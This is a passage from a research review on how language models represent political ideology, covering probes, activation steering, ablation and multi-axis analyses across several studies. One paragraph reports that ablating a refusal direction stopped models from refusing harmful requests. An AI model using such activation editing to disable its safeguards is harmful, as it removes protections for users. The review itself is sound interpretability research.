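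Steering strengths aren't comparable across studies. Kim and colleagues' probe weights aren't scaled to length 1, so α = 20 can mean a larger push at one head than at another. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* uses vectors of length 1 and takes σ to be the standard deviation of the projections onto them. Its main setting, a strength of 25, therefore moves each steered head's projection by 25 standard deviations. The average Republican and Democratic tweets in Tam's data are less than two standard deviations apart. Each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so the total change may be less extreme, but the steered heads are far outside the range that ordinary text produces. The warning that unnatural activations can trigger pathways the model never otherwise uses applies here.

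For a direction u, ablation replaces an activation h with

h − (u · h)u

and for several directions it removes the component that lies anywhere in the space they span. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, explain why researchers need both operations. Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablation gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

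One problem with ablation is that it sets the projection to zero, which may not be politically neutral. Suppose Democratic tweets have an average projection of 2 and Republican tweets an average of 6. Ablation would put every activation past the Democratic average. Setting the projection to the midpoint, 4, would avoid this.

### Shifting essays and questionnaire answers

In the largest essay experiment, Kim and colleagues asked three models for a statement on an issue and supplied the opening words, "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They used nine issues, from abortion and gun control to trust in science, with seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 and six values of K. They generated one essay for each combination, for a total of 3 × 9 × 7 × 6 = 1,134 essays.

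GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. To check its ratings, the researchers had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate some of the essays. The average human rating agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the check covered only 21 essays, all by Llama 2, so it barely tested whether GPT-4o can tell slightly conservative text from neutral text.

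With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna, each calculated from 189 essays. The average rating became steadily more conservative as the strength rose, and steering more heads had a larger effect. The correlations probably understate the steering's reliability because they pool all nine issues. If a model's unsteered essays on climate change are further left than its essays on immigration, that difference lowers the correlation even when steering moves both by the same amount. Steering was most reliable for immigration and abortion and least reliable for issues such as free speech and trust in science, perhaps because the range of positions on those issues is narrower.

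Steering can change an essay's rating by adding a conservative position without removing the liberal one. At strength 20, for example, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

Steering also worked on two events that came after the model's training data ended, the 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers and the ADVANCE Act, a US law promoting nuclear energy. The prompt listed the basic facts of each. With 21 essays per topic, the correlations were 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike, both only just above the usual threshold for statistical significance (about 0.43). The essays on the law are stronger evidence than these correlations. Llama 2 supported the law at both −20 and 20, but the left-steered essay stressed the climate and marginalised communities,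 while the right-steered one stressed independence from Russia and China. The model can't have memorised partisan arguments about a law that didn't exist yet, so it must have applied more general political associations to the facts in the prompt.

When the steering strength exceeded 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent. One essay on abortion that Mistral wrote at a strength of −50 ended by repeating "or are not able to work" over and over.

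*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* measured the effect of steering with the Political Compass Test instead of essays. For Llama 3.1 8B, it computed the steering directions as differences between the mean activations for 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. It used probes only to choose which 256 heads to steer, a quarter of the total. In English, steering moved the model's position the intended way for all 11 wordings of the instructions, and almost every answer remained usable.

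The same English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but they made some answers unusable. The table shows the average number of unusable answers, out of 62 statements, at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
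| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, the model left more than half the questionnaire unanswered, so its new position on the compass reflects only the statements it could still respond to. Conservative steering did more damage than liberal steering in Romanian, while the reverse was true in Turkish. Neither a general effect of large pushes nor the study's suggestion that the model had less training data in these languages would explain why the more damaging direction differs between them.

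All of these methods add the same vector whatever the model is writing about. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the vector to suit the text. At each attention head, it sorts the activations for left- and right-leaning statements into two to six clusters per side. It then pairs each cluster on one side with a cluster on the other so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. During generation, one version uses the direction best aligned with the current activation, and another uses the direction of the cluster nearest to that activation.

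The experiment used Llama 3 8B and pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The model received left-leaning statements not used to find the directions, and another model judged whether it had turned each one into a right-leaning statement. It did so in 12% of cases without steering, 37% with a single direction at the selected heads, and 46% with a single direction in the residual stream. The two versions of IDEEA reached 51% and 46%. IDEEA's gain over a single direction at the heads is substantial, but its best result was only 5 percentage points above that of the single residual-stream direction and varied by about 8 points between test folds. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that political steering needs several directions.

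The same comparison included a sparse autoencoder feature chosen for the target concept. With this feature strengthened, the model produced right-leaning statements in 0.2% of cases, far fewer than without steering. A feature's label is therefore not enough to predict how strengthening it will change the model's output.

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B as it completed 150 unfinished sentences about disputed issues, and describes three kinds of change. The first is a reversed stance. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer and more effective system. When steered right, it described a "nightmare for taxpayers". On a 15-dollar minimum wage, it cited benefits for 41 million workers when steered left and a cost of 1,200 dollars per family when steered right.

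Sometimes steering changed only the vocabulary and style of argument. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed the repeal, but the left-steered one quoted a Democratic senator while the right-steered one cited medical associations. The model also invented statements and attributed them to real people. The passage on Medicare for All included a made-up quotation from a Republican congressman, with a made-up estimate of the tax increase. Other completions attributed invented statements to Barack Obama and well-known doctors. Tam points out that the model usually picked people who fit the steered side, so the direction must be linked to knowledge of which side people belong to.

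Tam prints completions for only five of the 150 prompts and gives no scores, so it is hard to say how often steering worked. Even these five are mixed. Three shifted as expected, and the completions on Obamacare kept the same stance. The fifth prompt, on adding justices to the Supreme Court, fails as evidence of a systematic shift left or right. The left-steered completion opposed the idea, which is the usual conservative position, and the right-steered one called it a power grab by Trump and then argued that it would be constitutional.

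It is also unclear how much of the invention is due to steering. Tam prints no unsteered completions for comparison, and small language models often make up quotations when they continue a sentence that sounds like news. The model even invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction. Counting false attributions in steered and unsteered completions of all 150 prompts could settle this.

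Tam also tried five everyday questions. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Asked about the American Dream, it referred to a book by the Black essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates or to an episode of a conservative podcast, depending on the steering. Recommendations for cars and home energy showed no partisan pattern. The direction thus also affects cultural associations, much as Zhang's probes responded to cattle and public transport in photographs. Using it to correct a political lean could therefore change travel advice as well.

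Removing the direction gave uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral biographical note. But it described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care, which is a conservative view, and still described repealing Obamacare as leading to a public health crisis. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true: the lean may be spread through the model's weights, partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or later layers may restore what ablation removed at layer 18. A fourth is that zero may not be the neutral point on this direction. Setting the projection to the midpoint between the two parties' averages would be an easy way to test this.

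### Judging bias, voting and drawing

If a direction represents ideology in general, steering along it should affect tasks other than writing opinions. Zhang tested three such tasks in a 2025 conference paper, using probes fitted to lawmakers' names in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the first task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers on six topics, and the steered models had to classify each one as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative when it was steered left, and labelled the same statements liberal when it was steered right. Zhang compares this to confirmation bias in people, in that the model judges every text from its new position and so places it further toward the other side.

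A simpler explanation is that the model had merely become more likely to write like a conservative. The prompt asked whether the statement was "biased", and complaints about liberal bias are common in conservative writing, so such a model might call everything liberal without assessing the statements. The order in which labels change as steering strength increases could distinguish the two explanations. If the model's reference point moves, moderate statements should change label before extreme ones.

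Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang reports the correlation between steering strength and the average label for each model and number of heads. For Llama 2 it lies between −0.72 and −0.99. For Llama 3.1 it is 0.88 with 8 heads, −0.55 with 32 and 0.94 with 64, and Qwen's also changes sign once. (The signs don't match the paper's coding, in which liberal is 2 and conservative is −2, so the calculation presumably used the reverse.) Each correlation is calculated from only seven averages, one per strength, and measures how closely they follow a straight line. A tiny shift and a complete reversal could therefore both give −0.98. A correlation that changes sign with the number of heads is hard to reconcile with one ideological axis that every task uses in the same way.

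In the second task, models played a liberal or a conservative and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Models playing a liberal chose Biden almost regardless of steering. When the models played a conservative, steering shifted Llama 3.1's choices in the expected direction and hardly changed Qwen's, while Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right. Zhang concludes that voting choices may depend on something other than the direction for political discourse, and that training models to be agreeable may also counteract the steering.

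But the assigned role nearly determines the answer. A model playing a liberal already picks Biden almost every time, so steering it left can hardly make that choice more likely, and steering it right has to overcome an explicit instruction. Zhang similarly suggests in the 2026 thesis that the role may fix the model's internal state before steering begins. Steering without a role would be a fairer test, although it wouldn't explain why Llama 2 moved in the wrong direction.

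In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Zhang had GPT-5 classify the results but did not check its classifications against human ratings. The rewrites moved left at −30 and right at 30. Left-steered text stayed fluent and took on phrases like "systemic oppression", while right-steered text tended to become incoherent. This asymmetry may come from the model's training, as Zhang suggests. It could also arise if unsteered text isn't in the middle of the range in which the model can write fluently.

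Zhang's thesis extends steering to Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens in the same layers that process text. With the prompt "A politician", steering left gave softer facial expressions and steering right gave stiffer, more severe ones. Pictures of Hillary Clinton changed more at strengths of −100 and 100. Steering left showed her in a Zhongshan suit, the high-collared jacket associated with Mao Zedong, among crowds, and steering right showed her in black leather under dark lighting. A direction based on votes in the US Congress has no obvious reason to lead to Chinese communism. It may connect to broader ideas of left and right, or steering this strongly may have unpredictable effects. These are a few chosen images, and without images steered in random directions for comparison, we can't tell which changes are political.

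### What causal evidence requires

Moving the text in the intended direction is only the first requirement for a causal claim. Six tests would make the case that a political direction causes political output:

- Dose-response: a stronger push produces a larger change, and a push the other way reverses it.
- Random directions: pushes of equal size in random directions change the politics much less.
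- Ablation: removing the direction weakens the political slant.
- Fluency: the text stays coherent at strengths that change its politics.
- Side effects: length, accuracy and unrelated opinions stay about the same.
- New tasks: the effect appears in tasks unlike the one that supplied the direction.

The next table shows which of these tests each political steering study included. A dash means the study reports no such test for political steering.

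| Study | Dose-response | Random directions | Ablation | Fluency | Side effects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | steady trend in three models | – | – | mostly lost beyond ±30 | longer liberal essays on some issues | essays, including on later events |
| Tam | – | – | often left a lean | – | changed answers to some everyday questions | sentence completion |
| Zhang | direction varies by model and task | – | – | often lost at ±30 | – | mixed results |
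| *Multilingual Political Views* | three strengths | – | – | kept in English, often lost elsewhere | – | questionnaire in five languages |
| Wang and colleagues (IDEEA) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The empty column for random directions is the most serious gap. The three models in the essay experiment leaned liberal when unsteered. If that lean came from their chat training, steering in any direction that weakened the training's effects could make their essays look more conservative. The essay results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because opposite pushes moved the text in opposite political directions, whereas general damage should have similar effects both ways. But opposite pushes along a random direction could also happen to make text more liberal one way and more conservative the other. Researchers would need to steer along perhaps a hundred random directions, measure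 the trend for each, and check that the political direction's trend is well outside their range. In Xun's experiments on Pythia, directions from nearly perfect probes usually failed this kind of comparison.

Directions that represent something other than politics are a stricter comparison, because activations vary along them. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along emotion directions and had them answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Only Mistral-7B gave informative results, because Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave fixed answers to 89% and 95% of the questions. In Mistral, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right, but the resulting ranking of parties remained stable in all 84 steered conditions.

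So a direction doesn't have to be about politics to change political answers. If one party's tweets were angrier than the other's over the period Tam studied, the probe would partly pick up anger, and some of its steering effect could come from emotion. To check, one could measure the overlap between the political and emotional directions and steer with the emotional part removed.

Hollbeck and colleagues also extracted a direction that separates deontological reasoning, which judges acts by moral rules, from consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by their results. In Mistral, steering with this direction changed answers on moral dilemmas as predicted, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and stance, but had no effect on either of two political tests. In Gemma, it had no effect even on the dilemmas. The Mistral result is mildly reassuring because it shows that a direction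 can affect answers on its own subject without changing political answers.

Side effects can also distort the measurement. In the truthfulness experiment by Wang and colleagues, steering Llama 2 along a single direction raised the share of true answers from 93.7% to 95.7%, but the share of informative answers fell from 63% to 55%. The measure of truth counted evasive replies as true. Similarly, a judge of political lean may rate evasive or broken text as neutral. Ablation could then appear to remove a political lean when it has only made the model's answers vaguer.

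Ablation and addition can also give different results when both work properly. Suppose a model writes conservative text if either of two directions is active, one for ideology and one for a Republican speaker. Adding the first is then enough to produce conservative text, but removing it changes nothing while the second is active. If the model instead needs both directions, removing either one stops the conservative text, but adding only one doesn't produce it.

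Wang, Miehling and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They took one direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones, so by both tests a single direction controls this behaviour. But when the prompt told the models to refuse everything, removing the direction did not reliably stop the refusals. For refusals in general, even five directions taken from examples of refusing and helpful replies didn't give reliable control.

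Political text may behave in the same way. A model can take a conservative position because a user asked for it, because it is playing a senator, or because it leans that way by default, and these may not all depend on one direction. Tam's uneven ablations are what we would expect if they don't. A useful experiment would remove the same direction in each of these situations and score the results separately. It would also help to connect steering with the model's ordinary behaviour, since steering along a direction can produce conservative text even if the model's unsteered conservative text doesn't depend on that direction.

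### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The direction that best predicts ideology may not be the best one to steer with. The clearest political evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared steering at different layers of Llama 2. When they steered heads in layers 1 to 21, the correlation between steering strength and the text's slant was 0.540. In layers 22 to 32 there was almost no correlation (−0.022), even though probes predict ideology well from those layers. The seventh-most predictive head in the whole model is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.840.

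The late layers may hold information left over from earlier steps that the model no longer uses, or too few layers may remain to turn a change into different wording. The comparison may also be uneven. The researchers give a total of 96 heads without saying how many were in each group. If they took the 96 best heads overall, far fewer would have been in the late layers. Steering the same number of heads in each group would remove this doubt.

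The matrix Q is another possible reason for a gap between a probe's accuracy and its effect in steering. The probe is fitted to a head's output before Q converts it, so the fit does not depend on Q. If Q shrinks the probe's direction almost to nothing, the probe can still predict ideology accurately from the head's output, but a push along that direction barely changes the residual stream. Comparing the length of Qθ across heads would show how often this happens, without any new text.

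Results also depend on how researchers calculate a direction. Tam's trained probe was much better than the difference of means for reading. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used the difference of means for steering, citing earlier work on truthfulness in which that method steered better than probe weights.

A small example shows how both choices can be right. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records political position plus how heated the language is, and the second records only the heat. Four tweets might look like this:

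| Tweet | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Calm Democrat | −1 | 0 |
| Heated Democrat | 1 | 2 |
| Calm Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Heated Republican | 3 | 2 |

The Democrats average (0, 1) and the Republicans average (2, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction separates the parties poorly because the heated Democrat and the calm Republican have the same first entry. A probe can separate them better by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives −1 for both Democrats and 1 for both Republicans. The probe's direction is proportional to (1, −1).

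For steering, (2, 0) works better than the probe's (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) to the calm Democrat gives exactly the calm Republican, while adding (1, −1) gives (0, −1), which has less heat than any real tweet. The probe includes its second entry only to cancel noise in the first. This helps with measurement, but adding that entry to the activation also changes the tone, even if later layers calculate political position just as the probe does.

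Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique either. Wang, Miehling and colleagues calculated directions for safety refusals in three ways and found several distinct ones that controlled the behaviour about equally well. A political direction that steers successfully may also be one of many, so researchers who find different directions in the same model haven't necessarily made a mistake. Tam's two directions at layer 18 would be a good test case. Steering the same 150 prompts with each, at equal strength and with blind ratings of slant and tone, would show whether the direction that predicts political orientation less accurately is better for steering.

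## Whether politics is one left–right axis or several

Two political directions found in the same model may be two estimates of one axis, or they may belong to separate axes, such as economic and social policy. The probes from Kim and colleagues and from Tam can't distinguish these cases, because each study used one label per lawmaker or tweet. A linear probe fitted to one label returns one direction, even if the model uses several.

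### Ways of counting dimensions

One way to test whether political issues share an axis is to train a separate direction for each issue and compare the directions by cosine similarity. Two random directions with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so chance is very unlikely to produce even 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 is still a small overlap, since moving one unit along the first direction changes the projection onto the second by only 0.1. Noise can also make one axis look like two. If two probes estimate the same true direction with independent errors, and each has a cosine of 0.7 with it, the cosine between the two estimates is only about 0.49. To rule this out, researchers can estimate each direction twice, on separate halves of the data, and check whether two estimates for the same issue are more similar than estimates for different issues.

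For more than two directions, the effective rank summarises all the pairwise cosines in one number. One version is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise cosines. For four directions with the same cosine c between every pair, this equals 4/(1 + 3c²), which is 4 if c is 0 (perpendicular directions), 2.3 if c is 0.5 and 1.2 if c is 0.9.

The effective rank of the activations themselves is less useful, because sentences differ in much more than politics. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for 100 pairs of contrasting sentences on political leaning in three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. From these they calculated a conceptor, a matrix that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights where the activations are larger. The sum of the weights, which is an effective number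 of dimensions, was 197.3, 197.9 and 191.5 in the three models. The maximum for 200 sentences is 200, so these figures mostly reflect the number of sentences.

Their comparisons between concepts are more informative. They took the ten strongest directions for each concept and measured the overlap between pairs of these sets, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50, and political leaning and sentiment by 0.19. This suggests that the two social issues share part of their representation. However, the formula doesn't subtract the average activation first, so one of the ten directions for each concept is probably close to the average for any English sentence. That alone would add about 0.1 to every overlap.

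The conceptors also steered political text somewhat better than single vectors did, moving Gemma-2-9B's output towards the target in 60% of cases on 500 prompts, against 51% for the better of two single vectors. But neither vector ran from left to right, because both were computed by averaging the activations for left- and right-leaning sentences together. The result therefore doesn't show that a single left–right direction is insufficient.

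Researchers can also ablate the first direction and train a new probe on what is left, or test whether a probe trained on one issue or country works on another. All these methods need speakers or texts whose positions on the suspected axes vary independently. If everyone in the data who favours higher taxes also favours abortion rights, a probe for one position will work just as well for the other.

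### Four axes in eight models

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate political axes in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They used the four axes of the 8values quiz. To build a dataset, they collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a site that compares news coverage across the political spectrum, and had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about the event in each headline, roughly 10,000 in all. They told GPT-4o which concept to support and gave it related terms, such as "wealth redistribution" for economic equality and "laissez-faire" for the market.

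The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression probes on statements not used to train them, taking the best layer of each model.

| Axis | Left | Right | Topics include | Llama 3 8B | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | taxes, jobs, banking | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy | 0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Civil | liberty | authority | guns, abortion, free speech | 0.92 | 0.85–0.92 |
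| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, LGBTQ | 0.97 | 0.91–0.97 |

Averaged over the four axes, accuracy ranged from 0.92 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.96 for Llama 3 8B. The difference of means scored between 0.64 and 0.92. A third method, which Hu and colleagues call RepE, uses the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most (their first principal component). Its best accuracy was 0.84, and in some models it did no better than guessing.

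The prompt may have raised these accuracies. For this test, Hu and colleagues added the words "The leaning is" after each statement, which cues the model to classify it. The probe may therefore partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

The civil axis was the hardest in every model, perhaps because its labels are less consistent. Hu and colleagues count liberty as left and authority as right, but American conservatives are usually the ones who appeal to liberty on guns. GPT-4o had to write as a left-leaning assistant that supports liberty, and these two instructions conflict on gun control.

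To see whether the axes were separate, Hu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions at each layer. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the RepE directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, although equality counts as left and authority as right. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. They call the early similarity a confound and conclude that later layers separate the two concepts.

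Shared vocabulary could also explain the early similarity. "Regulation" is among the terms for both economic equality and civil authority, and early layers may represent a statement's words more than its political position. The similarity could also be politically meaningful, because both concepts give the state more power and a model could represent them on one axis from less to more government. Calling this a confound assumes that the quiz's division into left and right is correct.

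The sign of the 0.85 also may not be meaningful, because a principal component has no natural positive end and the researchers have to choose which end to call left. If the component barely separated left from right in layer 8, that choice would be close to arbitrary, and the similarity could as easily have been −0.85. The −0.17 in layer 28 is too large to be chance, but it is still a weak relationship.

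A further test compared the four probes with a single left–right probe trained without regard to axis. The single probe did well on additional statements from GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell on new statements from the 8values questions and an AllSides exercise for rating one's own bias. The four separate probes stayed accurate on this new material, which is the study's best evidence that one direction doesn't capture everything. However, the terms given to GPT-4o came from the same quiz as some of the new statements, so the separate probes may have benefited from shared vocabulary.

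Hu and colleagues ran this comparison both on each probe's own axis and on all the new statements together. If the economic probe works best on economic statements, that supports separate axes, but if it also sorts statements about religion and borders correctly, the axes must share a direction. In discussing the results, they report only that the separate probes kept their high accuracy, without distinguishing these cases.

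Hu and colleagues also steered the models, usually in layers 15 to 25, and tracked the effect with the logit lens, which applies a model's final vocabulary step to earlier layers to show which words are becoming likely. When they asked Mistral-7B about the social impact of taxing the rich to provide for the poor, steering right made "negative" the leading candidate, but "subject" replaced it in the last two layers, possibly as the start of "subjective". Llama 3 8B similarly moved towards "neutral" when the steering opposed the view in the prompt. Late layers can therefore override a political direction, so a failure to steer is weak evidence for a second political axis.

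A stronger test of whether the axes are separate would steer the model along the economic axis and measure its answers on religion or free speech. If the axes are separate, the economic answers should change and the others should stay about the same. Hu and colleagues don't report this test.

### Whether GPT-4o's wording separates the axes

GPT-4o's wording could by itself produce much of the separation. The economic statements and the statements about society draw on different lists of terms and cover different topics. A probe trained on the economic statements learns to distinguish "redistribution" from "deregulation", while one trained on the statements about society learns to distinguish "science" from "religion". The probes' directions would differ even in a model that stored all political positions on a single axis.

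The shared author could also have the opposite effect and make the four directions look more alike than they are. GPT-4o wrote every left-leaning statement while playing a left-leaning assistant, and may have given them all a similar tone. The high accuracies don't show which effect is larger.

A better dataset would combine positions on two axes in statements about the same subject. For example, one writer could argue for higher taxes to fund religious schools, and another for tax cuts so that parents can pay for them. Both favour religious schooling but disagree about economics. Two more writers could oppose religious schooling, one from each side of the economic debate. The two labels would then vary independently, while the topic and most of the vocabulary stayed the same. Using several human writers would remove GPT-4o's style, and a word-count classifier would show how much of the separation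 comes from vocabulary.

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined two issues, globalization and the economy, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In layer 28, left, centre and right texts lay roughly in order along one dominant direction for each issue. The paper analysed each issue separately, so it doesn't show whether the two directions are the same.

### The gap between Tam's two directions

At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means separated the congressional tweets by party with an AUC of only 0.715, while the trained probe reached 0.945. Tam inferred from this gap that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. But the trained probe is also a single direction, so one direction is enough to reach 0.945. The gap means only that the difference of means was a poor choice of direction.

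Correlated noise alone can produce such a gap. Suppose each activation has two entries, and within each party the entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The party averages differ by one unit on the first entry and are identical on the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The direction of the best linear probe is the inverse of the covariance matrix times this difference, which is proportional to (1, −0.9).

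Along both (1, 0) and (1, −0.9), the party averages are one unit apart. What differs is the spread within each party. It is 1 along the first, while along the second the variance is

1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

and the standard deviation is about 0.44. For bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.76 for the difference of means and 0.95 for the probe. The parties differ on only one entry, and the second helps only because it allows the probe to subtract noise. With a correlation of about 0.93 and party averages 0.8 units apart, the same model reproduces Tam's two figures.

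The example also shows how probing again after ablation can mislead. After we remove the probe's direction, (1, −0.9), a new probe still reaches an AUC of about 0.63. This can look like a second political dimension even though the first direction already held all the activation's information about party. A fairer check is to compare how well both projections together predict party with how well the first does alone. Here, adding the second doesn't improve the prediction.

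Removing the difference of means erases party more effectively than removing the trained probe's direction, even though the difference of means is worse for reading party. After it is removed, both parties have the same average along every remaining direction, and in this example the AUC drops to 0.5. Tam's ablations removed the trained probe's direction, which may be one reason some completions kept a political lean.

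### Narrower features within the partisan direction

Tam's sparse autoencoder provides better evidence for several dimensions. Tam trained it on the model's activations for the tweets. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, and at most 64 are active for any one tweet. A probe using only these features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the full activations in the same kind of test. By the last layer the two were nearly equal, at about 0.94.

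Of the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18, five have clear partisan content. One responds to Republican attacks on the administration over subjects such as the tax authority and immigration enforcement, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. For each of these two, the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from one party. Others respond to crime and inflation, or to advocacy on abortion and guns. Another of the ten responds to heated language from both parties, with 16 of its top 30 tweets from one party and 14 from the other.

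Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, measured how much single features contribute to the partisan score. At the same steering setting, the feature for attacks on the administration moved the score about an eighth as far as the full probe direction did, and a feature for progressive advocacy had a similar effect in the other direction. The probe's direction therefore combines many features, and two tweets can get the same score for entirely different reasons.

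The left–right axis also combines things other than policy. On average across 84 test prompts, about 34 active features pushed the assistant model's score towards the Republican side and about 30 pushed it towards the Democratic side, nearly cancelling out. The largest contributor to the remainder was a feature for numbered lists, cited statistics and formal language. Of 20 top tweets for this feature, 18 were Republican, on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. The features for policy were inactive on all 84 prompts.

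This decomposition is more convincing than the AUC gap because it identifies what the components respond to. But the number of features can exceed the number of political dimensions. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so a single left–right axis could appear as several features, such as one for conservative text about crime and another for conservative text about taxes. Tam also interpreted the features by reading their top tweets, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature responds to a political position or to the topic that goes with it.

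The same tweets could provide a sharper test if a researcher averaged each feature's activation for each politician and then compared politicians within one party. If Republicans who score high on the crime feature also score high on the features for taxes and immigration, one axis may explain most of the differences. If these scores are unrelated, the party label combines several separate axes.

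### Congress and the European Parliament

Labels from outside the United States can combine political positions differently. Nourji used scores for 695 members of the European Parliament that sat from 1999 to 2004, calculated from their votes with the same method used for the US Congress. The first of the scores' two dimensions runs from left to right, and the second from support for European integration to opposition. A communist and a nationalist may both oppose integration from opposite ends of the left–right scale, so a single number could not represent their positions on both dimensions.

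Nourji probed only the first dimension. The best heads reached correlations of 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the 116th Congress. Correlations fell by 0.08 to 0.17 for European members outside the fitting data, but by at most 0.023 for members of Congress. Probes for Congresses from the same years worked almost as well as those for the recent one, so the age of the data doesn't explain the difference. Nourji suggests that the models may have seen less English text about the European members, or that the European left–right scale may not match the American one.

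Despite the lower accuracy, the same heads tended to be useful for both Congress and the European Parliament. Nourji's rankings of the heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 between the two, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for the name-reversal control. Nourji interprets this as a partly shared structure for political ideology.

The prompts could explain some of the similarity. The prompts for Congress and the European Parliament were almost identical, while the control prompt had a different instruction and ending. The heads may carry any kind of information about a named speaker at that point in the prompt. A better control would use the political prompt and probe for the same politicians' birth years.

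Even if the same heads encode American and European ideology, they may do so along different directions. Each head in Llama 2 outputs 128 numbers, so the two directions could even be perpendicular. A test for a common axis would apply the weights fitted to Congress directly to the European members, but Nourji compares only the ranking of heads. Kim and colleagues did apply their American probes to foreign parties, and the results varied widely by country.

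The European data could also be used to test whether politics has one dimension or several more directly than anything discussed so far. The left–right and integration scores describe the same people, and the prompts would be the same for both. A researcher could fit a probe to each score and check whether each probe predicts its own score better than the other one. Nourji has already extracted the necessary activations.

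### Answers on several axes

Questionnaires and simulated votes show how models' answers vary across several axes, but they don't show how many directions the models' activations contain. A model could store two axes separately and combine them only when it answers.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, system prompts describing a political persona and then a 70-item quiz with four axes. Most prompts concerned only one axis, but the models' positions shifted on others too. They tended to become both economically left and socially progressive, or both economically right and traditional. Mixed positions were rare, and when the researchers explicitly requested them in smaller trials, the models still tended to produce the usual combinations.

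In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had mostly small models vote on real parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They used the votes to place the models on two scales from an expert survey of parties, an economic scale and a cultural one running from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. On the Dutch motions, the models' economic positions resembled those of progressive parties, but their cultural positions were much more moderate. On the Spanish motions, the models lay almost on a diagonal line, as if one dimension were enough to describe them. But the researchers learned the conversion from votes to positions from at most 15 parties per country. If the two scales are correlated among those parties, the conversion itself could place the models near a diagonal.

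Changing the language of the prompts shifts models' political answers but usually preserves their relative positions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages and found that switching languages often moved a model by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass. A left-wing libertarian persona still stayed closer to its own quadrant than to the right-wing authoritarian one. This is compatible with models sharing a two-dimensional map across languages, but also with them simply following the persona's instructions in each language.

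### How far US politics is sorted

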